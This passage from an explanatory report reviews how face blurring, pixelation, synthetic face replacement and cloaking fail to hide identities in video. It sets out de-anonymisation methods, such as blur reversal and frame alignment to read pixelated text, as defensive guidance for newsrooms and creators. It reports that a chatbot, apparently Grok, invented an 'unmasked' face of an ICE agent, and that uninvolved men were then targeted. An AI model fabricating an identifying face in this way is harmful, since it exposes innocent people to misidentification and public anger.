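Restored faces were slightly less accurate for people who were not in the collection than for people who were. On a scale where 0 means the same facial features as the original, the heavily blurred pictures scored 1.50. Restored faces scored 0.71 for people in the collection, before the final sharpening. For people not in the collection, they scored 0.86 when Revelio detected that the person was missing and 0.78 when it did not. No other tool scored better than 1.16 in the main heavy-blur test.

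Zhai and colleagues call these restorations highly successful and suggest that relatives, friends or managers might recognise someone from a published one. This is plausible, since acquaintances can recognise faces from poor pictures, but the researchers did not test it with anyone who knew the people shown. Their evidence consists of similarity scores and a few example images.

### The false unmasking in Minneapolis

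In January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Eyewitness videos showed him wearing a mask. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026) reports that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him, and that within hours a picture of a man without a mask, apparently generated by Grok, was circulating widely.

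The name Steve Grove spread along with the picture. NPR could not establish where the name came from, so there is no evidence that anyone derived it from the generated face. At least two men with that name became targets of public anger, though neither was connected to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack. He told a local newspaper that he was not in Minnesota, did not work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. Another was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which said it believed a coordinated disinformation campaign was under way. NPR, the *Star Tribune* and other news organisations identified the agent as a different man.

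Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement has a "tendency to hallucinate facial details". The resulting picture may be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

Only the Revelio restoration draws on evidence about the hidden features, though the Minneapolis picture may look just as convincing. When a creator blurs a face, each blurred pixel still depends on that face. A cloth mask blocks the light from the lower face, so any two men with the same eyes and forehead would have produced the same video, and no program could work out which of them was underneath. A recognition program might use the visible eyes and forehead, but Grok had to make up the rest of the face.

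Some people who work on this problem treat the two cases as the same. In June 2026, anlen and Ivens, in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, described the Minneapolis picture as a reconstructed face that someone could compare against databases. Someone could run that search, but the face is partly invented, so the results would be people who happen to resemble it.

A correct match can lead the police to a protester, or a former partner to someone in a friend's vlog. A false match harms people who may never have been near the camera. Blurring exposes people to both risks, because a careful attacker can restore a blurred face fairly accurately, while a casual user with a general tool gets a convincing but wrong face. Solid masking prevents accurate restoration, but a chatbot can still invent a face over a black square as easily as over a cloth mask. Viewers need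 to know that such a picture is worthless as evidence.

### What human rights groups and newsrooms do now

WITNESS, the organisation whose findings YouTube cited when it introduced face blurring, used to recommend blurring with few reservations. Its older guidance on eyewitness footage, *Field Notes*, calls blurring "an effective way to protect identity". But in their 2026 article, shirin anlen of WITNESS and Gabi Ivens of Human Rights Watch write, "Blurring, as we have known it, is over." They also argue that YouTube's tools date from an earlier technical period and may give less protection than they appear to.

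As part of their evidence, they ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial AI tools, which produced plausible faces. They accept that these may not have been the children's real faces, but say the results suggested age, sex and ethnicity. Those details may also be partly invented, since general tools did poorly against heavy blur in the Revelio tests.

Another of their examples is a criminal who hid his face with a spiral effect almost 20 years ago. Investigators identified him by reversing the effect in Photoshop. A spiral mostly moves pixels around without averaging them, so it is much easier to undo than a Gaussian blur.

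In 2024, Human Rights Watch changed how it films people who need anonymity for their safety. Its teams, anlen and Ivens explain, no longer rely on darkness, blur or later editing. They film the person facing away from the camera or behind an object, or film only a shadow, and they keep landmarks and other identifying features out of the shot. This is the safest approach available because there is no original to restore or leak. But it requires control of the camera, so it can't help with footage that witnesses have already shot.

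For existing footage, the experts whom anlen and Ivens consulted most often recommended solid blocks of colour over faces, tattoos, number plates and anything else that identifies people. The two hesitate to adopt this everywhere, because a black square can strip the humanity from a picture of abuse and weaken its effect on viewers. They discuss two alternatives:

- **Replacing the face before blurring it.** Anyone who reversed the blur would then find a synthetic face. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, Photoshop produced an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. They worry about the credibility of evidence that an organisation has altered with generative AI, and about the synthetic face resembling a real person.
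- **Combining several kinds of damage.** An editor could shrink the picture, compress it heavily, add noise, and vary the blur over time. The Revelio experiments support this only in part, since an attacker who trained on compressed pictures recovered most of the accuracy. Extra layers cost an attacker time and effort, which is all that anlen and Ivens claim for them.

They have settled on publishing fewer pictures, only those with real value as evidence. Human Rights Watch also withholds information about where people filmed. Its March 2026 statement on its work in Iran (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes a video that its researchers had traced to a main road in a small town. Someone had clearly filmed it from an apartment building, and security forces were visiting homes and searching phones for people who uploaded such videos. Blurring faces in the video could not have protected the person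 who filmed it. The researchers left out the name of the town.

Newsrooms have changed less. The BBC's editorial guidelines have long told staff to prefer blurring to pixelation because pixelation can be reversed, and the *Fairness* section of the 2025 edition still does. The warning about pixelation is reasonable, but the confidence in blur is out of date. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods, including pixelation, and found Gaussian blur the least private.

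The rest of the BBC's advice is sounder. Staff must ask whether a contributor wants to hide only from the general public or also from close friends and family. They must also consider hair, clothing, gait and voice, and details that viewers could piece together.

The BBC has also tried synthetic faces. Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024) contains the broadcaster's account of a 2022 documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally keep their identities private. The producers feared that blurring so many faces would weaken the film and make the interviewees look like wrongdoers, so they used computer-generated faces instead, with the interviewees' consent. A caption disclosed the change whenever an altered face appeared. The method cost extra and forced the crew to film all key interviews on one day, under identical conditions.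 The BBC considered it a success but had not studied how audiences reacted.

CBC News in Canada considered the same technique for crime victims but rejected it. Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI* attributes the decision to doubts about how audiences perceive synthetic media and concern for the victims' privacy. CBC typically blurs faces and alters voices.

More people are asking for their faces to be blurred. *Anonymous dissent* (Canella and Bock, 2025) reviewed 26 articles published between 2020 and 2024 about protesters who wanted journalists to blur their faces. Journalists who agree should cover the faces completely, because the police may well have reference photographs of the people in the crowd.

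Software companies have so far changed little in response to Revelio. Zhai and colleagues want photo editors to display a warning beside the blur function and stop advertising it as a way to anonymize faces. Apple and Adobe confirmed receiving the findings and said their security teams were investigating. The PyTorch team replied that its software had no inherent flaw because the team had never presented Gaussian blur as a privacy tool. The researchers then wrote to four photo apps that do advertise blurring for privacy, but none had replied when the paper went to press.

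## Replacing faces with synthetic ones: the FairDeFace tests

Revelio can restore a blurred face because every blurred pixel still depends on the real face. Face replacement removes the real face, so such an attack has far less information to use, but viewers still see someone talking and smiling. In the *FairDeFace* tests (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who knew which replacement tool had altered a photo failed more than 90% of the time to name the person. However, a program that could compare the altered photo with the original often still found a match. Replacing only the face also leaves the person's body, clothes and walk unchanged.

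### How software replaces a face

*Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, 2026) describes AnonNET, a system that replaces faces in videos of people talking. It first splits the video into scenes and groups the faces it finds, so that a person who reappears gets the same new face. In each scene, it picks the frame in which the person looks most directly at the camera. A recognition program estimates the person's age, sex, ethnicity and expression from that frame, and AnonNET turns the estimates into a short written description.

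The system then masks the face, and a diffusion model fills the gap. The description determines what sort of person appears. A line drawing and a stick-figure pose, both taken from the original frame, keep the head at the right angle and the features in plausible places. Because the new face depends partly on the old one, AnonNET checks whether the two are too similar. It converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. If the two embeddings are too close, the model generates another face, following the drawing and pose less strictly.

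To animate the still picture of the new person, AnonNET measures how the head, eyes and mouth move in the original video and warps the picture to match, frame by frame. Every frame in a scene comes from the same picture, so the face is unlikely to drift. On one set of clips, the average difference between neighbouring frames was 0.011 before replacement and 0.013 after, where 0 means no change. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which replaces the whole body, generates frames in sequence, using earlier ones as a reference.

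AnonNET took about 160 hours to process 50,000 clips on one professional graphics card, or under 12 seconds per clip. It can't yet handle several people on screen at once, which rules out most street vlogs. It also leaves the sound unchanged.

In still portraits, a recognition program picked the right person as the closest match for 4.1% of the replaced faces, and a second program did so for 1.7%. For video, Egin and colleagues measured how steady and good the picture looked, but not how often a program could recognise the person.

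### Cloaking: the same face to people, a different one to machines

Cloaking keeps the real face but makes small changes to its pixels. People barely notice these changes, but the changes shift the face's embedding towards somebody else's. The tool finds them by testing on recognition programs it has access to, and they are meant to mislead other programs too. A former partner watching the vlog could still recognise the friend, even if the cloak were perfect.

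The best-known tool, Fawkes, was released in July 2020 to spoil the photo collections of face recognition companies. If all of a company's labelled pictures of the friend are cloaked, its program should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise her in an uncloaked photograph, such as one from a security camera.

The protection lasted less than a year. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found that Fawkes was ineffective against a recognition model published in March 2021. A rival tool, *LowKey* (2021), failed against a model the researchers adapted from an OpenAI image system released in the same month as the tool. They also showed that an attacker didn't have to wait for new models, by running public photos through the cloaking tools and using the results to train a program that recognised people despite the cloaks. They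 could also detect cloaked pictures almost perfectly.

Once somebody has copied a photo, its owner can't update the cloak, so the cloak has to fool every recognition program built later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that people who trust a cloak may post photos they would otherwise have kept private, and so end up worse off.

Newer cloaks do better against existing programs. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only one photo of the user. It generates eight synthetic pictures of that person and works out a single pattern of changes to add to any later photo. In tests on two collections of 500 people, six standard recognition programs failed to pick the right person as the closest match 81–88% of the time on average. None of the six had trained on the cloak's output, so the results don't address the objection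 that attackers can adapt their programs or wait for better ones.

In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) defend the more modest aim of buying time. They note that people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times but few use such tools regularly, partly because the changes are visible and unflattering. Their own cloaks imitate Instagram filters, and participants in a 630-person study found them more acceptable. Buying time makes sense if the danger will soon pass, but it helps less against a company that keeps photos for years, because a program trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30.

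People can also apply the idea before filming. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) presents face-paint patterns that significantly reduced the performance of every recognition model tested in simulations. Paint appears in every frame without editing, but few people would wear it in everyday life.

### What FairDeFace tested

Developers usually test their tools on pictures and attacks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues ran seven tools through the same attacks, using collections of still photographs sorted by sex and ethnicity. One collection, BFW, contains 25 photos of each of 800 people, divided equally among eight groups.

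In a verification attack, a program compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Here, the attacker had the original photo that the tool had altered. This is a severe test, but it is realistic if the friend has posted the original elsewhere.

In an identification attack, the attacker tries to name the person in an altered picture from a list of candidates. The attacker knows which tool altered the picture, runs other photos of each candidate through it, and trains a classifier on the results. In one version, the candidates come from every group, and in the other, the attacker already knows the target's sex and ethnicity. The researchers tested Fawkes differently to suit its purpose. The attacker trained only on cloaked photos and then tried to name people in ordinary ones.

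The last three columns of the table give the share of attacks that failed, averaged across the collections.

| Tool | What it does | Photos it could process | Verification | Identification | Identification, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Pixelation | Coarse mosaic | 100% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | Generates a new face | 100% | 76% | 96% | 94% |
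| DeepPrivacy | Generates a new face | 100% | 69.5% | 97% | 94% |
| DP-Snow | Turns a share of the pixels grey | 100% | 58% | 79% | 73% |
| K-Same | Averages the face with similar ones | 99% | 42% | 94% | 93% |
| CIAGAN | Generates a new face | 85% | 39.4% | 91% | 97% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | Cloaks the face | 72% | 2% | 37% | 31% |

Pixelation gave the best protection but badly degraded the pictures. A face detector found a face in only 46% of the pixelated photos, compared with 100% of those from DeepPrivacy2. DeepPrivacy2 was the best of the seven methods for a creator who wants a natural-looking video.

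The 2% result for Fawkes understates its protection. A cloak barely changes a photo, so a program that has the original will nearly always match the two, and Fawkes was not built to prevent that. The identification test is fairer to Fawkes. The attacker failed to name 15–17% of people without a cloak and roughly twice that share with one. Most people remained identifiable, which agrees with what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found four years earlier.

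The replacement tools' high scores on the identification test probably overstate how well they hide identity. The attacker trained only the classifier on altered faces and used the ordinary version of ArcFace, which had not been trained on replaced faces, to produce the embeddings. Training the recognition program itself greatly improved recognition of blurred faces, and a similar attacker might do better here too.

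Results for the same tool can also differ widely between tests. ArcFace matched about 60% of the photos altered by CIAGAN to their originals, but in the tests by Egin and colleagues, recognition programs picked the right person for only 0.2–2.2% of CIAGAN's faces. The first test was verification, where a new face fails if it is similar enough to the original to pass a fixed threshold. The second was a search, where a new face fails only if the right person is a closer match than everyone else in a collection of thousands.

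The threshold in FairDeFace was probably lenient as well. At a setting where ArcFace accepted 84% of pairs showing the same person, about the same share as in the verification test, it also accepted 10% of pairs showing two different people. Some of ArcFace's matches between new faces and originals may therefore be accidental. Face++, a commercial service, recognised untouched faces better than ArcFace but failed more often to match replacements to the originals. It missed 91–97% of the faces from DeepPrivacy2 and 83–85% of those from CIAGAN.

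Fawkes produced no output for 28% of the photos and CIAGAN produced none for 15%, because their face detectors missed the face. Both failed more often on Asian women and Black men. A creator who ran a folder of photos through such a tool without checking the results could post some of the faces unaltered.

### Differences between groups

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues measured fairness by comparing each tool's success rates for every pair of groups. By the loosest of their five criteria, a tool counts as biased if its success rate is at least a fifth lower for one group than for the other. For example, a tool that defeats the attacker for 80% of white women but only 60% of Black men is biased against Black men.

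By this measure, CIAGAN was biased in 20 of the 28 pairs of groups in BFW when the verification attack used ArcFace. DeepPrivacy2 and pixelation were biased in none. In a second collection, with six groups, CIAGAN was biased in eight of the 15 pairs, DeepPrivacy2 in two and pixelation in none. Fawkes also scored badly, but with success rates of 1–4%, the ratios between groups mean little.

Against ArcFace, a face recognition program, most tools protected Black men least well. Often, ArcFace recognised Asian people's unaltered faces less reliably, and the tools also hid their faces less reliably. All the tools except K-Same protected men less well than women.

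The pattern changed when Face++ was the recognition program. The two DeepPrivacy tools protected white people slightly less well than others, Asian people were protected best, and CIAGAN was biased against women. A claim that a tool is unfair to a group therefore needs to name the recognition program. This is a problem for users, who rarely know which program someone will run on their video.

### One person, several cameras

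All these tests used one picture at a time. At a party or a protest, several people may film the same person from different sides, and each may hide her face with a different tool or not at all. *SoK* (Amar, Moured and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 41 publications on anonymising video, found that researchers have largely ignored this situation. None of the face-replacement methods in its main comparison handles more than one camera.

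A second camera can give an attacker a fuller description of the friend, since one view may show her profile and another her walk. If each tool invents its own face, the mismatch also reveals that the faces were replaced. Someone who matches the two clips by time and place will see the same coat and gestures with two different faces, and can ignore the faces and concentrate on the other details.

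Giving her the same new face in every view removes the mismatch. A system called DisguisOR does this for operating theatres, where several cameras record the staff. It builds a three-dimensional model of each person from cameras that also measure depth, puts a generic face on the model, and draws the result into every view. Amar and colleagues point out that this needs special cameras and takes too much computing to run in real time. People who film each other on their phones would also have to share their footage with the faces still visible.

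Reusing a synthetic face is also risky for someone who posts regularly. If the friend wears the same one in every vlog, it works like a pseudonym. Anyone can find all her appearances by searching for that face, and one slip that reveals her name identifies her in all of them. The safest compromise is probably for everyone who films an event to give her the same synthetic face, and to use a new one for the next event.

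### Recognition from body, clothes and gait

A body-matching program works much like face recognition. It turns a picture of the whole body into an embedding and ranks stored pictures by similarity. In 2026 tests by Sun and colleagues, blurring the face hardly hindered such a program. Its first match was right every time when people wore the same clothes and 86.6% of the time when they had changed clothes. A synthetic face would hardly have protected them either, because the program did not rely on the face.

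The drop of about 13 percentage points shows how much the program relied on clothes in that footage. Hair, build and posture were enough for most of the other matches. Matching people can be much harder in other footage, but *Generative Video Anonymization* reports that hiding only the face made no difference there either.

Gait recognition software typically extracts a walker's outline from each frame, then compares how the outline changes over a stride and how fast the stride repeats. It can work when the person is too far away for a usable picture of the face. Amar and colleagues describe several attempts to disguise a walk. One early system distorted the outline but left the speed and timing of the steps largely intact. A later one separates the shape of the body from the timing of the stride and alters both.

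Replacing the whole body does not solve this if the tool copies the original poses, as *StablePrivacy* does. Amar and colleagues argue that developers should disguise appearance and movement together.

Faces move in characteristic ways too. AnonNET copies the friend's head movements, blinks and smiles onto the new face so that the video doesn't look lifeless. People who know her well may recognise her habits of expression, and any tool that keeps the conversation lively will preserve some of what makes her recognisable. Filming her seated would at least keep her walk out of the video.

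### Misled viewers and accidental lookalikes

Viewers can tell when a face has been blurred, but they may mistake a synthetic face for a real one. AnonNET's videos scored slightly higher than the originals on an automated measure of picture quality. Egin and colleagues offer their altered clips for research on detecting deepfakes.

Labelling the video, as the BBC did in its documentary, tells viewers that the face isn't real. A caption in the picture is better than a note in the description, which disappears when someone reposts the clip. But even with a label, viewers will still read emotions from the face, and those may be wrong. According to software estimates, DeepPrivacy2 preserved the original expression in only 39% of photos and the apparent ethnicity in 52%. AnonNET preserved the expression in 75% of high-quality portraits and 53% of poorer ones. A slightly wrong smile does no harm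 in a vlog, but it changes the testimony in an interview with a witness, so the caption there should warn that the expressions may be inaccurate.

The other objection is that the new face may resemble a real person. Wei and colleagues count an altered face as successful only if it matches neither the original person nor anybody else. No tool can guarantee that. If a recognition program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search for any face among 100 million people will return about 100 wrong names. AnonNET checks the new face only against the person it replaces. 3PFS, a system in the survey by Amar and colleagues, makes this problem worse by giving pedestrians the faces of real people of matching age and sex.

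Developers could compare each new face with a large database and discard close matches. This would reduce the risk only for people in the database, which would itself threaten privacy. An openly artificial face is a simpler answer. Amar and colleagues describe painted-looking faces for interviews and cartoon figures for sign-language videos, which nobody would mistake for a real passer-by. If creators find these too ugly and use realistic faces instead, the risk depends on what the person in the video appears to be doing. A stranger who resembles the synthetic friend in a shopping vlog has little to fear, but one who resembles a synthetic rioter could face the kind of accusations that followed the false unmasking in Minneapolis.

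## Masking signs, number plates and screens: the Privacy Blur tests

Giving the friend in the vlog a new face does little to protect her if the shop sign behind her is still legible. Software can sometimes read a sign even after the creator has obscured it. In *Privacy Blur*, a comparison of filters from December 2025, Mahloujifar and colleagues partly reversed a common blur and then read 88% of the characters on number plates. The same attack failed on coarse pixelation, but Hill, Zhou and colleagues had recovered pixelated sentences almost perfectly in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (2016). Whether pixelation protects text in a video therefore depends on the kind of text.

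### Finding text and deciding what to hide

Programs that read text in video usually detect words in each frame, link the detections across frames, and then read the words. Motion blur and passing objects cause errors at every stage. *TraRA* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reduces these errors by giving a vision-language model all the pictures of a word at once, so it can combine letters visible in different frames. This raised the share of words read correctly on road footage from 79.4% to 81.9%.

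Small words are hard to follow through traffic. On a standard tracking measure where 100 is perfect, Tran and colleagues' system scored 74 for one collection of videos but only 4 for road footage. The measure also penalises misread words, so it overstates the difficulty of masking, which depends more on locating words than on reading them.

After finding the text, the software has to decide whether it is sensitive. Face detectors don't need this step, since every face can identify somebody. Whether text is sensitive depends on its meaning and setting. A drinks logo on a T-shirt reveals little about the wearer, but a street name shows where she was. A shop name that is harmless on a carrier bag can reveal where someone works if it appears above the door she unlocks every morning.

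Fixed rules are a poor way to decide which signs to mask. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) leave traffic signs unmasked because the information on them is public. That makes sense for a mapping company, but a direction sign naming a village would help a former partner find someone. Their system uses a vision-language model to find anything else that could identify a person. In 1,525 street pictures, it picked out 1,107 items that ordinary detectors had missed, including 418 signs and other pieces of text.

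The model was much worse at marking exactly where sensitive items were. On a separate collection, it covered 25.9% of the sensitive area, compared with 78.0% for a detector trained on that collection. Much of that area was faces and bodies, so the figures are only a rough guide to performance on text. The system also took 133.5 seconds per picture, so a ten-second clip would take more than 11 hours.

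Wrong decisions about what to hide can cause more leaks than the filter that hides it. Zaree, Malayil and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, built a tool that blacks out parts of a photograph before a user sends it to an AI model with a question. A small language model judges which text the question requires, and the tool masks any other text it finds. In photographs set aside for testing, an attacker could still recover 15.3% of the private text that the tool should have hidden. The researchers examined 30 of these leaks and found that in 28, the tool had wrongly judged the text necessary.

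Hiding everything on a list of sensitive items leaks less but makes pictures less useful. On another set of photographs, an attacker could recover 10.0% of the private text with this approach, compared with 23.3% with the selective tool. But an AI model answered only 30.4% of questions about the photographs correctly, compared with 86.5% with the selective tool. Vlogs are even harder to mask well because they come with no question to indicate what must stay visible.

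Software that must read text before deciding whether to mask it may also leave text unmasked if it cannot read it, even though a patient viewer might still make out the words. *Beyond Blanket Masking* (2025) found that text-recognition software often failed on blurry, dark or distant photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people. Zaree and colleagues' tool therefore also looks for objects that carry text, such as documents and signs, and can mask the whole object.

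*Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draw boxes around sensitive text directly. For now, a person should still check the result. For *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a collection of video from wearable cameras, AI models flagged frames containing name tags, number plates or account details, and people then searched for anything the models had missed.

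### Pixelation and candidate comparison

Pixelation gives a block k, b pixels wide and b pixels high, the average value

Pₖ = (1 / b²) × (sum of the b² pixel values in block k)

A block of 16 by 16 pixels therefore reduces 256 values to one. Many arrangements of pixels have the same average, so nobody can calculate the original from the average, but very few of those arrangements look like text. If a block contains a black digit on a white background, and a 1 covers 40 pixels while an 8 covers 90, the averages are about 215 and 165 on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. The two digits could then be distinguished by the shade of a single grey square.

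An attacker can exploit this by guessing. The attacker types a candidate text in the same font, pixelates it with the same grid, and measures how far the result is from the published picture:

D(candidate) = sum over all blocks of (published average − candidate's average)²

The candidate with the smallest difference is the best guess. A four-digit number has only 10,000 candidates, which a computer can test quickly. Often it needs far fewer tests, because changing one digit alters only the blocks that the digit touches. If no block covers two digits, the attacker can test each digit separately, which takes ten comparisons per digit, or 40 in all.

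This shortcut doesn't work on faces, because they don't come from a small, fixed set as letters and digits do, and the same face looks different whenever the light or the expression changes. The attacker needs photographs of the right person, as Revelio does. Text can also be easier to check, since bank and card numbers contain check digits that expose many wrong guesses.

The security company Bishop Fox released Unredacter, a free tool that attacks pixelated text. In *Never, Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text*, the company says it uses only black bars in its own reports.

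### Recovery from moving footage

Movement gives an attacker more averages to work with. Take a single row of pixels, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, under a block eight pixels wide. The block first shows A₀, the average of x₁ to x₈. If the text then moves one pixel to the left while the grid stays still, the block shows A₁, the average of x₂ to x₉. Subtracting one from the other gives

8 × (A₁ − A₀) = x₉ − x₁

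If x₁ lies in the white margin beside the text, the attacker knows its value and can work out x₉. The next shift gives x₁₀, and so on along the row. Rounding and compression introduce errors, but more frames help to average them out. Movement gives the attacker no new information if the grid follows the text exactly, because every frame then contains the same averages.

In March 2025, the developer Jeff Geerling pixelated the contents of a folder in a YouTube video and offered $50 to anyone who could read them. Three people succeeded in less than a day, using slightly different methods. *It's easier than ever to de-censor videos* (Geerling, 2025) explains how one of them lined up the folder window across many frames and combined the pixel data. The first attempt, with the window selected by hand, came out blotchy, but better alignment and more frames made the text perfectly legible. Geerling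 doubts that the attack would have worked if he had not moved the window around on screen.

The method can also work on camera footage. In *Recovering redacted information from pixelated videos* (2022), the security firm Positive Security filmed a letter with a phone and pixelated the bank account number. After lining up and overlaying the frames, it could read every digit except one, which could have been a 1 or a 7. Commercial AI software for sharpening video had not made the number readable. The firm then tried a number plate from a television documentary and narrowed four digits down to two possible readings, but could not check them.

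Sometimes text meant to be hidden can be read without reversing the filter. In another documentary, Positive Security found a web address that was legible for a few frames because the blur had failed to follow it. Correcting the video afterwards may draw attention to the mistake, since anyone who downloaded the first version can compare the two.

### The Privacy Blur tests

Mahloujifar and colleagues, who work at Meta, compared Gaussian blur, pixelation, pixelation with added noise, and a black patch, which they call cropping. They attacked pictures of text rather than faces to avoid identifying real people. The pictures showed handwritten digits, house numbers from Google Street View, and 400 number plates.

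The reversal attack starts with random noise as a guess at the original. It blurs the guess, compares the result with the published picture, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps thousands of times. A program trained on clear pictures then tries to read the final guess.

Reversing an exactly computed blur is a well-studied problem, but common software only approximates the blur. The image library PIL, for example, approximates a Gaussian blur with several rounds of simpler averaging and rounds the results each time. Mahloujifar and colleagues reproduced these steps exactly so that their attack could account for them. They assumed that the attacker knew the filter, its settings and the blurred area, which makes the test a worst case for privacy.

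Attackers have succeeded with less preparation. In 2020, *The Guardian* published a photograph of a letter to a victim with the address blurred. In *When in doubt, don't blur it out*, Fisher (2020) reports recovering the full address, including the small raised "th" in the street number. For a demonstration on a picture of his own, he used a ready-made program, SmartDeblur.

*Privacy Blur* also tested an attacker who trains a reader on obscured digits labelled with the correct answers. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) had already used this approach on handwritten digits. The table shows the share of characters that each attack read correctly. The pixelation settings give the number of blocks across and down the whole picture.

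| Filter | Plates, reversal | House numbers, reversal | House numbers, trained reader | Handwriting, reversal | Handwriting, trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker blur | 88% | 84.2% | 84% | 79.8% | 97.6% |
| Stronger blur | 60% | 55.4% | 72% | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 55.1% | 23.4% | 83.5% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 | 23% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 14.7% | 51.2% |
| Pixelation, one block | 22% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 22.1% |
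| Pixelation and noise, 4 × 4 | 24.5% | 25.9% | 49.2% | 23.8% | 80.9% |
| Pixelation and noise, 2 × 2 | 23% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 12.4% | 47.7% |
| Pixelation and noise, one block | 22% | 19.6% | 15.4% | 4.3% | 22.0% |

Blur did worst in every column. The program could read 35% of plate characters under the weaker blur and 26% under the stronger one. Reversing the blur raised these figures to 88% and 60%. If errors were independent, an attacker who reversed the blur would read all seven characters of a plate correctly about 41% of the time under the weaker blur and 3% under the stronger. But a partial reading can be enough to identify a car if the attacker also knows its make and colour.

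Reversal added almost nothing to pixelated pictures. Pixelating a picture a second time with the same grid changes nothing, so the pixelated picture fits the attacker's search perfectly, as do countless others. The remaining scores are mostly lucky guesses. About 19.6% of the house-number digits in the standard test set are 1s, so a program that always answered "1" would score as well as the reversal attack did on the coarser settings. The researchers suggest that the plate reader scores about 22% without any useful information because it was built for plates with a fixed structure.

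A trained reader did much better, identifying 83.5% of handwritten digits correctly at 4 × 4 and about half at 2 × 2. With a single block, it still got 22.1% right, roughly twice the rate expected from random guessing, probably because some digits contain more ink than others. No such reader could identify digits behind a black patch, because the patch looks the same whatever it covers.

The plate results are weaker evidence for pixelation than they seem. A 4 × 4 grid over a whole plate has only four columns for about seven characters, whereas the same grid over a single digit covers it with 16 blocks. The researchers also had too few labelled plates to train a model to read obscured ones, so they tested only the reversal attack, which pixelation resists best.

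Software trained for poor images can read number plates well. In Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues' *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (2026), the winning team read 82.13% of plates completely, using five low-resolution images of each. These plates were unclear because of distance and poor conditions, not a privacy filter, so the result does not show that such software would defeat coarse pixelation. But the winners benefited from several frames and a limited set of plate formats, and an attacker with a video of a car would have both.

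### Adding noise

Pixelation with added noise, or DP-Pix, shifts each block's average by a random amount. *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022) sets out the reasoning. If two pictures differ in at most m pixels, each by up to 255 levels of brightness, a block's average can differ by at most 255m/b². Random shifts large enough to swamp that difference make it hard to tell which picture lies underneath. The typical size of the shift is

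255m / (b² × ε)

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, it is about 32 levels.

Strong noise can make pixelated pictures much harder to re-identify. In *Sanitization of Multimedia Content* (2022), a trained program re-identified 96.25% of ordinary pixelated pictures, 82.5% with noise at ε = 0.5, and 17.5% with stronger noise at ε = 0.1. *Privacy Blur* used much weaker noise, with a typical shift of about 10 brightness levels if its scale runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. This probably explains why noise changed its results so little.

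In video, drawing new noise for every frame would weaken the protection further, because an attacker could average the frames. Averaging 300 frames of a motionless sign would reduce a typical shift of 10 levels to about 0.6. The software should therefore keep the same noise on each sign throughout the video.

### Why Hill and colleagues could read pixelated text

Hill and colleagues tried to recover pixelated text from computer screens. They typed thousands of lines in a known font, pixelated them, and trained a hidden Markov model, a type of statistical model, on the results. The model learned which blocks each group of letters produces and which letters tend to follow one another. The researchers scored each reading by how many corrections it needed. A perfect reading scored 100%, and one that scored about 70% still made sense. On English sentences in four fonts, average scores ranged from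 91% to 96%, even with blocks as large as the font size.

Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the finer pixelation and simpler material in earlier studies. Finer pixelation cannot fully explain it, because a block as large as the font size can cover more than one letter.

The type of attack matters more. *Privacy Blur*'s reversal attack accepts any picture that fits the blocks, while Hill and colleagues considered only pictures of text. An attacker can also produce accurate examples of printed text, because every "e" in a given font and size looks nearly the same, whereas house numbers vary in style, angle and lighting. *Privacy Blur*'s results show the effect of this variation, with the trained reader scoring 83.5% on clean handwritten digits but 55.1% on house numbers with the same grid.

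Language patterns also help a model recover pixelated text. If a block covers both letters of "qu", its average is the same as for "uq", but a model trained on English will choose "qu". Hill and colleagues trained and tested on sentences from the same collection, which may have made the task easier. On seven-digit bank account numbers, where no digit predicts the next, accuracy fell as the blocks approached the font size. Coarse pixelation can therefore hide a random number while leaving a sentence recoverable.

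The attacker first has to identify the font, its size and the position of the grid. Finding the position was often the slowest part, and accuracy dropped quickly if the grid was off by a pixel. Even so, Hill and colleagues say they recovered the text from every real redacted image they examined.

A screen recording or a screenshot of a chat resembles their documents, so pixelation is unsafe there. A shop sign filmed from across the street is closer to *Privacy Blur*'s house numbers. But an attacker who knows the town has a short list of possible shops and may find street photographs of their signs. Even fairly coarse pixelation might then leave enough colour and shape to identify the shop.

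### Choosing a filter

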